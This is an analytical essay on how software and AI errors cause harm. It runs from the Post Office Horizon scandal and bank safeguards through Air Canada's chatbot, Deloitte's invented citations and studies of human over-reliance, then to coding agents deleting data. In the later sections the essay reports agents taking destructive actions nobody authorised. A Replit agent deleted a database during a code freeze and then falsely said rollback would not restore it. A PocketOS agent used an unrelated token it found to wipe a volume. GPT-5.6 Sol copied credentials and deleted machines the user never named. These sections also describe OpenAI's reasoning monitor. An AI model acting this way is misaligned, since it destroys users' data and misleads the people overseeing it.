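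Appeal courts began overturning convictions in 2021, and Parliament then took the unusual step of quashing convictions by law. The 2024 Act quashed 611, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The average was roughly £120,000 each, though individual losses varied enormously. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid anything, according to The Justice Gap's summary of a parliamentary committee's report.

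The inquiry has not finished. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers redress and the effects on people, and leaves most of the evidence about who knew what to later volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that the other five volumes were still "some months away" from being ready. They remained unpublished at the end of November, when police said they were focusing on 15 suspects and preparing files for prosecutors. The government has also ordered an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon, including a system called Capture that was probably faulty too.

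An accountant can correct a false balance with one entry. The effects of the Post Office's false balances were harder to undo because people had been convicted and imprisoned on the basis of them. Only a court or an Act of Parliament can reverse a conviction, and nobody can give back a prison term. Whether an error is reversible therefore depends on what people have done because of it by the time somebody accepts that it is an error.

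### How banks live with errors

Banks make mistakes constantly, and customers mostly tolerate them if the bank finds them and corrects the accounts. Banks rely on several safeguards to do this, and each catches different mistakes. Most businesses use some of the same safeguards, so the misread invoice from earlier can serve as the example.

The oldest safeguard is double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction is recorded twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so total debits must equal total credits. If a clerk enters $2,500 on one side and $12,500 on the other, the totals differ and someone has to find out why. The method doesn't catch a wrong figure entered on both sides, because the totals still match.

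Catching that second kind of error requires comparing the books with a record that somebody else keeps, such as a supplier's statement or another bank's list of payments. This is called reconciliation, and it works because two organisations seldom make the same mistake about the same transaction. But reconciliation usually happens after the payment, so banks also limit the size of transactions and require a second person to approve some of them. When an error still gets through, the bank makes an equal and opposite entry, called a reversal, and keeps the original so that the books show what happened.

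| Safeguard | Effect on a $2,500 invoice that someone enters as $12,500 |
|---|---|
| Double-entry books | None, because both sides show $12,500 |
| Limit of $10,000 per payment | Blocks the payment |
| Second approval | Stops the payment if the approver looks at the invoice |
| Reconciliation with the supplier's statement | Reveals a $10,000 overpayment afterwards |
| Reversal | Corrects the books, but recovers the money only if the supplier or its bank returns it |

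In the expected-loss formula, the limit and the second approval raise the catch rate, while reconciliation and reversal lower the severity of whatever gets through. Suppose again that a system misreads 100 out of 10,000 invoices, at $10,000 each. A second approver stops 80 of the payments. Reconciliation finds 18 of the remaining 20, and the suppliers return the money after about $100 of staff time per case. The company loses $20,000 on the two payments that nobody finds and $1,800 on the rest. The system's error rate is still 1%, but the loss is $2.18 per invoice, before the approver's wages, compared with $100 if nobody checks.

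In April 2024, Citigroup made a much larger error, crediting a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported the following February. The employee who entered the payment and a second employee assigned to check it both missed the mistake. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances about an hour and a half after the payment was posted. Citigroup reversed the payment some hours later, and no money left the bank.

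The sum was nearly three times the annual output of the US economy, but the mistake did almost no damage. Its size probably helped, since a mistaken credit of $2,800 would have been much harder to spot. More important, the false entry stayed inside Citigroup's own books, where the bank could cancel it without asking anyone. Knight's trades were with other firms, which had no reason to reverse them.

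The second employee's failure is a reason not to assume that checks fail independently. If they did, two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1%. But two people looking at the same confusing screen may well make the same mistake. The third employee was looking at the balances instead, so had a separate chance of noticing.

These safeguards also depend on the institution being willing to believe its own records may be wrong. The Post Office had accounts, cash counts and regular complaints, which are roughly what a bank uses to find errors, but it was unwilling to consider that a discrepancy might come from a fault in the computer.

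### Foreseeing, tracing and reproducing an error

Knight is a clear counterexample to the claim that only AI agents cause harm by acting. Horizon is a weaker one, because people at the Post Office chose to act on its figures. But it shows that a program's answer can do as much damage as an action when an institution enforces it automatically. Neither case rules out the narrower claim that an agent's errors are harder to foresee, trace and reproduce than faults in written code.

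The older cases show little foresight about how coded software could fail. When Knight reviewed its controls, it never considered that the router might malfunction. But anyone who had asked could have described the worst case in advance, because the router could only send orders, and a limit on orders would have covered it. An agent that can run any command on a company's computers can do harm in many more ways, so it is harder to write limits that cover them all.

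Investigators could easily trace Knight's loss to one flag and one server. Tracing Horizon's errors took years of litigation, partly because the bugs appeared intermittently and partly because the people who understood them did not tell the postmasters. An AI agent's mistake may not come from a faulty line of code, since its language model's behaviour comes from training. Agents often leave a log of the commands they ran, which can be easier to read than a trading system's records but may not explain why the agent ran them.

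Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box*, an article on AI tools that sort evidence in criminal cases, describes how prosecutors who use such a tool depend on training and design decisions that another company made and may keep secret. The article concerns document review and offers no measurements, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Fujitsu also knew things about Horizon that its users did not, which suggests that this kind of secrecy doesn't require AI.

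The difference is probably clearest when someone tries to reproduce a failure. Power Peg would have flooded the market every time an order with that flag reached it, so Knight's engineers could in principle have repeated the failure on a test machine. An agent given the same instructions may do a task properly nine times and wrongly the tenth, so one correct rerun is very weak evidence of what happened in the original run.

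This also creates a problem for the presumption that computers work correctly. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, submitted to the Ministry of Justice's review, argues that both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it are outdated now that the justice system uses AI models with uncertain outputs. Both rules depend on whether the computer was operating properly. That test is useful for an accounting system, which gives the right balance if it operates properly and people enter the right figures. But a language model can operate exactly as its developer intended and still state something false, as Kalai and colleagues' analysis of birthdays implies, so proof that it was working would not show that its answer was true.

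Repair differs in a similar way. Knight could prevent another Power Peg failure by deleting the old code from all eight servers and checking that it was gone. A company whose agent has made a mistaken payment may have nothing comparable to delete. It can change the agent's instructions or switch models, but it then has to rerun the tests to find out whether the mistake has become rarer. In the meantime, it still needs a limit on what the agent can pay.

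## Harm from a wrong answer alone: Air Canada's chatbot and a fire alarm

A payment limit does nothing to control a tool that cannot make payments, so the worst-case argument relies instead on the reader's chance to check an answer before acting on it. That chance helped little in the Horizon case. In more ordinary settings, how much it helps depends on how hard the answer is to check and whether the reader has any reason to check it.

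### A refund that the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot wrongly replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims made after the trip.

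Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and a representative said the discounted fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed claiming the discount afterwards. Moffatt paid the full price, $794.98 for the flight out and, a few days later, $845.38 for the flight home. After months of emails about a refund, an Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The two sides still could not agree, and Moffatt brought a claim.

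The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them. Its better argument was that the correct policy was on another page of the site. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should "double-check" one part of its website against another,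 or why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

Checking the reply would have taken one click. But Moffatt had no reason to doubt it, and the page would only have shown that the airline contradicted itself. A passenger who noticed the contradiction could have phoned to ask which version was right, whereas Moffatt phoned to ask about the price.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost. The decision contains two $10 addition errors. It gives the price of the two tickets as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and the discounted cost of the first flight as $474.23 instead of $464.23. By the tribunal's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.

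Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have been a scripted program with no language model. The tribunal did not need this information, because its reasoning would have been the same for an ordinary web page.

### The alarm at JetBrains

In February 2026 a fire alarm went off at an office of JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* says employees were preparing to leave when an AI assistant in Slack, the company's messaging service, told them that the alarm was a scheduled test. The first-hand account, from Tagir Valeev, is narrower. Komissarova (2022), in *Once a Developer, Always a Developer*, introduced him as a Java tech lead at the company.

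On the day of the alarm, Valeev posted as tagir_valeev that a colleague had mentioned it in a Slack channel to see if anyone knew more. An assistant called Glean replied privately to her that "today's siren is just a scheduled test" and that she did not need to leave. It added that she should call the building's emergency number or ask at reception if she was unsure, or noticed smoke or people evacuating. The alarm was real, and Valeev included a picture of the fire brigade near the office. Valeev mentioned no injuries.

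One person therefore received a wrong answer and, as far as anyone has reported, came to no harm. The case still shows a weakness in treating advice as safe. *MIL-STD-882E* is more lenient with software that only informs an operator, provided no accident follows when the operator does nothing. Glean recommended doing nothing, which is dangerous in a fire.

The employee could have checked by phoning or going to reception, but someone in a burning building may not have time for that. She could also have left without checking. Leaving wastes a few minutes if the alarm is a test, while staying may kill her if it is real, so she should leave unless she is almost certain that it is a test. A wrong answer does the most damage here if it persuades people to give up an easy precaution they would otherwise have taken.

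An employee had some reason to believe Glean's answer about a fire drill. The AI Data Analytics Network describes Glean as a product that searches a company's own data to give "trusted answers", and that data may well include fire drill dates. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI tools that organisations offer to customers or staff. It warns that marketing a tool as reliable can suppress the scepticism a disclaimer is meant to raise.

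They also found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one trial, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they responded to its diagnostic advice. Specific information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Glean's caveat was fairly specific, since it named signs of a real fire, but it followed a flat statement that there was no fire.

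### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* calls the work an "independent assurance review". In July 2025 the department published the A$440,000 report, which cited invented sources. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, count three nonexistent academic references among the report's errors.

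A welfare academic told a journalist about the errors, and the journalist's enquiry reached the department. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, then asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day. Deloitte corrected the report and, in a note that Willison quotes, maintained that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the original price.

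Deloitte relied on a language model and the department relied on Deloitte, but checking would have been much easier for Deloitte. One of its staff could have found out in a few minutes whether a cited paper existed. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department could also have looked up the references, but genuine references would not have shown that the conclusions followed from them. To establish that, the department would have had to repeat much of the review it had paid Deloitte to do.

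The documented loss is modest, and there is no sign that the false citations changed any decision about jobseekers. An invented reference is also one of the easier errors to catch, because a search for it finds nothing. If a report cites a real paper for a claim the paper does not support, someone has to read the paper to notice.

### Whether people check less as tools improve

If people check less as their tools become more accurate, a better tool may not produce better results. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who must decide how long to check an AI's draft. In Lijo's example, finding an existing error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with one that gets through takes 600, so finding an error saves 590 minutes.

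Suppose the AI makes an error in a share *q* of its drafts. In the first minute of checking, the worker has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one, so that minute saves about *q* × 590 ÷ 5 minutes on average. It is worth spending only if it saves more than a minute, which requires:

*q* > 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%

The longer the worker checks, the less likely it is that an error remains undetected. The worker should stop when that probability falls to 0.85%. Lijo's formulas then give these results:

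| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the worker saves 8 minutes per draft but catches a smaller share of the errors, so just as many get through. The worker has made no mistake, since further checking would take more time than it saved.

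The danger comes from trusting the tool too much. If a worker believes the AI with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time, checking for less than a minute seems best, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers instead of people. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafting AI made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

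The worker in this model bears the full loss from a missed error, whereas an employee may bear little of it. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises a theoretical result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as an AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on whether the final result is correct, the cost of sustaining any checking at all grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

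Suppose, for example, that a company pays a clerk a bonus for each correct invoice. Checking an invoice takes effort that the clerk values at $1, and catches 90% of errors. If the AI misreads 1% of invoices, checking makes a correct result only 0.9 percentage points more likely, so the clerk gains from checking only if the bonus exceeds $111. If the AI misreads 0.1%, the bonus has to exceed $1,111. The company would do better to pay the clerk for checking, provided it can tell whether the clerk has done it.

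Even a motivated checker may do worse when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets and concludes that verifying highly accurate output can become more expensive.

The experiments on people show that they rely heavily on AI, but do not settle whether its accuracy causes that reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% when the suggestion was correct to 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 80% to 20%. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the results do not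 show how much of the drop was due to them.

People also defer to plainly unreliable tools. In experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, participants could consult a chatbot that gave wrong answers to reasoning questions about half the time, according to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026). In one of the studies, participants who opened the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong advice, PsyPost reported. Participants answered about 46% of questions correctly without help, but only 31% when the chatbot was wrong.

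Paying people for correct answers may not help much. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study by Valerio Capraro and Chiara Marcoccia in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and payment made little difference.

None of these experiments measured how much people checked a tool's output as its accuracy increased step by step, so the claim that better tools lead to less checking rests mostly on theory. There is stronger evidence that people often check too little even when a tool is bad, so a company should not assume that a person reviewing the output will catch most errors.

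### "The agent took no action"

Meta made the standard defence of answer-only tools after an incident in March 2026. Landymore reports in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* that an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer to an internal forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee acted on it. The answer was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could access company and user data they were not authorised to see.

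"The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question," a spokesperson said, adding that other checks by the employee would have avoided the incident. The first claim is not quite right, because posting without approval was itself an action. But an employee who believed the agent's answer, not the agent itself, changed who could see the data.

The defence is partly persuasive. Moffatt could have opened a link, the JetBrains employee could have walked outside, and Deloitte could have looked up a paper. None of these steps required technical skill or access to the tool's inner workings. Harm also happens more slowly when a person has to act on the answer. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while Moffatt bought two tickets in five days. A faulty chatbot can still mislead every customer who asks the same question, but each of them has to decide to act on the answer.

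The argument is much weaker when checking takes as long as doing the work. In another of Lijo's examples, two analysts use an AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other does not check and finishes in 6. The careful analyst still saves 56 minutes, but would save no time if checking and corrections took 84 minutes instead of 28.

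In that situation, people who use the tool save time only by leaving something unchecked, so telling them they could have checked amounts to telling them they should not have used it. The effort of checking seems to affect how people behave. According to research that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews, people rely less on an AI's recommendation when verifying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem themselves.

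The company that supplies an answer can often make it easier to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people judge whether statements were true, using examples where the AI was not very confident. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found, alongside the search results, raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on examples the AI had judged correctly. On examples it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 62% without help, not a significant difference. Blanchard and colleagues similarly report that citing sources reduces reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase it.

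Air Canada's chatbot linked to a source that contradicted its reply, but nothing in the reply suggested this. If the reply had quoted the sentence that ruled out claims made after travel, Moffatt could have seen the contradiction before buying a ticket.

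## Agents that deleted data: Replit, PocketOS and Codex

Jake Moffatt lost money only after acting on the Air Canada chatbot's answer and buying a ticket. A coding agent, which writes programs and runs commands on a computer, can do damage without anyone acting on its answers. Since July 2025, users of such agents have reported losing databases, emails and entire home folders to destructive actions, which delete or overwrite data, code or running systems. Some of these actions look like the slips programmers have always made with dangerous commands, but in others the agent took a step nobody had requested.

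### Replit's code freeze and an emptied inbox

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a service for writing and hosting programs in a web browser. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier version could not restore the data, but he tried it and recovered the data.

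The agent took a wrong action when it deleted the data and gave a wrong output in its statement about the rollback. If Lemkin had believed the statement, the data might have stayed lost even though Replit still had a copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an assistant called OpenClaw access to a Gmail account. According to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, Yue had first tried it on a test account, where it worked properly. On the main inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after Yue ordered it to stop. Yue said the real inbox was so much bigger that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost the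 instruction to ask before acting. If so, a test on a small inbox would not have revealed the problem.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder described what happened to its database in a long post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the agent was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The steps were:

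1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The login details it had did not match what the system expected.
2. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.
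4. It sent Railway one deletion request. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database, and the backups of the volume were stored on it too. All of it disappeared within nine seconds.

Crane wrote the post on Saturday 25 April 2026 and said the deletion happened the previous afternoon, so it happened on Friday 24 April. Several reports give the wrong date, including ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), which gives "Friday, April 25".

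Reports also differ on what PocketOS lost. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* says it lost three months of reservations, which was true when Crane wrote, because the newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything.

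The data turned out to be recoverable. Writing for Railway soon afterwards, Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again "with all their data". Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site in case a data centre fails, and the deletion had not destroyed them. By Railway's account, PocketOS permanently lost none of its data. PocketOS and its customers did lose the use of that data over a busy weekend, and the time they spent reconstructing it.

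For more than a day, however, nobody dealing with the outage knew whether the deletion was reversible. Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so anyone who had checked beforehand would have concluded that the data was gone. The rescue was also limited in scope. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same help. Someone replied that the two situations were very different, since Railway's safeguard was meant for the loss of a whole volume. An agent that had emptied the tables but left the volume intact might have done more lasting damage.

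### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home folder

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, with a version called Sol as its flagship. Within days, three users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had complained publicly:

- Matt Shumer, an investor and chief executive, said that Sol had deleted almost every file on a Mac during a cleanup task. The AI Incident Database dates this to 10 July.
- Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost a live database. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Sol had decided without any prompting to run "destructive integration tests". Such tests typically wipe a database and refill it with sample data, so they belong on a copy.
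- Joey Kudish, a developer, said that Sol had finished its task correctly and then begun a cleanup that nobody had requested. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that it passed a wrong or incomplete path to a second agent, which started deleting Kudish's home folder. Kudish had backups.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex engineering team, responded that OpenAI had looked into "a handful" of reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that, most commonly, Codex was running in full-access mode without a sandbox to confine its commands to certain folders. The model then tried to redefine $HOME, made "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home folder.

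$HOME is a variable, a name that stands for a value, and on Macs and Linux machines it normally stands for the folder with all of a user's files. Programs look there for their settings, so a programmer who wants a clean test may point it at an empty temporary folder. One way for this to go wrong is:

1. The agent runs a test with $HOME set to /tmp/test.
2. That setting applies only to the command that ran the test.
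3. The agent then cleans up by deleting $HOME, which by now stands for /Users/anna again.

Each command looks reasonable by itself, and the mistake is assuming that the name still means what it meant a moment earlier. This explains an emptied home folder well, but it does not explain why Sol ran destructive tests on Lemos's live database or why it began Kudish's cleanup at all.

OpenAI said such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in full-access mode, and promised a post-mortem within days, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Details of its fixes circulated in August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relying on The Decoder, reports that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also closed a route that could put users in full-access mode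 unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse variables such as $HOME and gave the model further safety training to discourage destructive behaviour. Neither account gives the number of people who lost data.

In November a user of the newer GPT-6 Sol posted a complaint on Codex's public bug tracker (lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). The user's title gives the cost as more than $10,000. This is one user's account, but the August fix for $HOME would not have covered this case, because rebooting a server does not involve temporary home folders.

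### "Honest mistake" or misaligned behaviour

OpenAI had described this kind of behaviour before any of the July reports. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI had simulated how the model would behave in OpenAI staff's coding sessions. An automated monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

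Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". One example is deleting data from cloud storage without asking for approval. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen Sol behave this way.

OpenAI's scale ranks how far the model departed from what its user would accept, whereas severity in the expected-loss formula measures damage. A level 3 deletion may therefore do less harm, if nobody needs the files, than a blameless mistake that ruins a company.

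OpenAI uses "misaligned" to cover much more than the hostile aims the word suggests to many people, and explicitly includes carelessness with destructive actions. It attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task combined with treating everything as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. Sottiaux's phrase "honest mistake" therefore does not contradict the system card. The phrase means that the model did not intend to destroy anything, and level 3 does not imply that it did. The card also includes a separate test for "accidental" destruction of data, on which Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

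The choice of word still matters because it affects what people expect to happen next. If the July deletions were accidents with one variable, they are evidence only about commands that use that variable, and a check on deletion targets should prevent most similar accidents. If they came from a general tendency to do more than the user asked, that tendency should also appear where nothing is deleted. The system card describes one such case, which a check on deletion targets would not have stopped. When a job could not read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running.

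The choice of word also affects who seems responsible. An accident in full-access mode sounds like a risk the user accepted, whereas misaligned behaviour sounds like a defect in the developer's product. OpenAI had a reason to prefer the first description when customers were complaining. But if Daily News is right about the added safety training, OpenAI changed the model as well as the software around it, so it did not treat the variable as the only problem.

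The incidents deserve different labels. When an agent deleted a home folder through a mix-up over $HOME, that was an accident in the ordinary sense, because it meant to delete a temporary folder. In another example from the system card, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one), which the user had identified by name. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the work running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. Sol's commands hit the machines it intended, but it was wrong to choose those machines. PocketOS belongs with this case, and so does Lemos's database if the tests ran as reported.

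OpenAI's method may miss some accidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can detect a plan to delete machines the user never named, but if the agent mistakes the user's folder for its own temporary folder, the reasoning may contain no sign of the mistake.

### Could a careless script or employee do the same?

A person could plainly have made many of these errors. In December 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command to delete three project folders but added "~/", which stands for the user's home folder, at the end (command quoted in Willison, 2025). Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a cleanup script that wiped a drive because of a misplaced backslash, and comments that the typo could have happened to anyone.

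More recent models have made similar errors. In August 2026 a developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had Claude write a script to delete temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Claude tested whether the script would recognise the home folder as dangerous to delete. The script did, but the test's cleanup step then deleted the home folder because the test and the cleanup used the same variable name. Guillemot recovered most of the data.

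In September a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but lead to another place on the computer, in this case the originals. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent's cleanup followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files. The script had some protection against this, but it did not cover folders nested deeply enough. A human programmer could easily have written the same script.

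One Codex deletion barely involved the model's judgement. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Windows user who asked Codex to look through files from earlier sessions. One file contained a copy of Codex's own safety instructions. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, treated that text as code and ran a deletion command in it, which erased the user's home folder. This was a conventional software fault that investigators could trace to a specific file and line.

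PocketOS does not fit the comparison with a script. A script for the staging task would have hit the credential mismatch, printed an error and stopped, unless someone had written instructions to look for another token and delete a disk. Even Knight Capital's router only ran code that a programmer had once written, but nobody at PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic wrote the step that deleted the database. That step came from the agent's ability to find a way past obstacles nobody foresaw, which is also what makes an agent worth using.

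An employee is therefore the better comparison. People improvise, use passwords they happen to find and delete the wrong things. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts other people's code, deleted a live database, believing the command was running on a different server. GitLab then discovered that several of its backup methods had not been working. An employee who did what the PocketOS agent did would have been reckless, but employees have done similar things before, whereas such behaviour is new for software.

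However, companies control staff and software in different ways, and neither way suits an agent very well. Traditional software cannot break a prohibition written into its code. Companies rely on staff to understand the rules, care about the consequences and worry about their jobs. An agent receives its rules as text, follows them most of the time, and has no job to lose. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and wants the controls placed in the systems that receive an agent's requests.

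Abdelwahab contrasts agents with people more sharply, arguing that a person knows why they are running a command and that live data is different from test data. Abdelwahab adds that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. This claim about agents is too general. OpenClaw did carry on, but in the September case Claude Code told the developer to "stop and read this" because it had broken something. Abdelwahab also works for the company whose system carried out the deletion, and so had some reason to emphasize the agent's faults.

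The number of copies matters more, because the same model works for thousands of companies at once, with the same tendencies at each, while a careless engineer works for only one. If Sol wiped a machine in one session out of a million, a single customer might never see it happen, but ten million sessions would produce about ten wiped machines.

### Whether users gave the agents too much access

The other common reply is that the victims had only themselves to blame. Most people who responded to the September deletion on Reddit thought that anyone with 48,000 valuable files should have kept a copy elsewhere. The developer admitted not using version control properly, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Vaughan found that every reported Codex deletion in July had happened in full-access mode with no sandbox, which is strong evidence that a sandbox helps.

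A later report does not fit the pattern, but it proves little because Codex may not have been the cause. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says that everything in a friend's Documents folder vanished on 22 September, the day they first used Codex on that Mac. They had not given Codex full access, and the log contained no command that would have deleted the folder.

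An agent's access explains why it could delete data, but not why it tried to. Users who turn on full-access mode agree to let Codex run commands without asking each time, but not to lose their files, which OpenAI said should not happen in any mode. Some users may not have chosen that mode, if it really could be turned on by accident. Crane had even less choice, having never meant to give the agent the token or known what the token allowed.

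According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, Lemos had defended the model in an internal discussion and attributed the first reported deletion to the user's settings. Then the same thing happened to him. He was an experienced engineer who knew about the risk but did not expect it to affect his own work, so warnings about full access are probably a weak safeguard.

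The permissions view is right about prevention here, since a sandbox limits the damage whatever went wrong. But the cause is still worth investigating, because an agent is not much use if people are afraid to give it the access it needs to do its work.

### Who was responsible at PocketOS

At least four parties contributed to the PocketOS deletion, and most of what they contributed had nothing to do with AI.

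| Party | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, which developed the model | Claude Opus 4.6 chose to delete a volume that nobody had asked it to delete |
| Cursor, which made the agent | Its advertised guardrails against destructive commands did not stop the request |
| Railway, which hosted the data | Its system deleted a live volume immediately, on the strength of a token created for managing domains |
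| PocketOS, the user | It left the token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere |

Changing almost any row would probably have saved the data or limited the damage, so asking which party caused the loss is less useful than asking who could have prevented it most easily. That was arguably Railway. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the older interface that the agent used did not. Within days, Railway extended the delay to that interface, which protects every customer from mistakes by agents and people alike.

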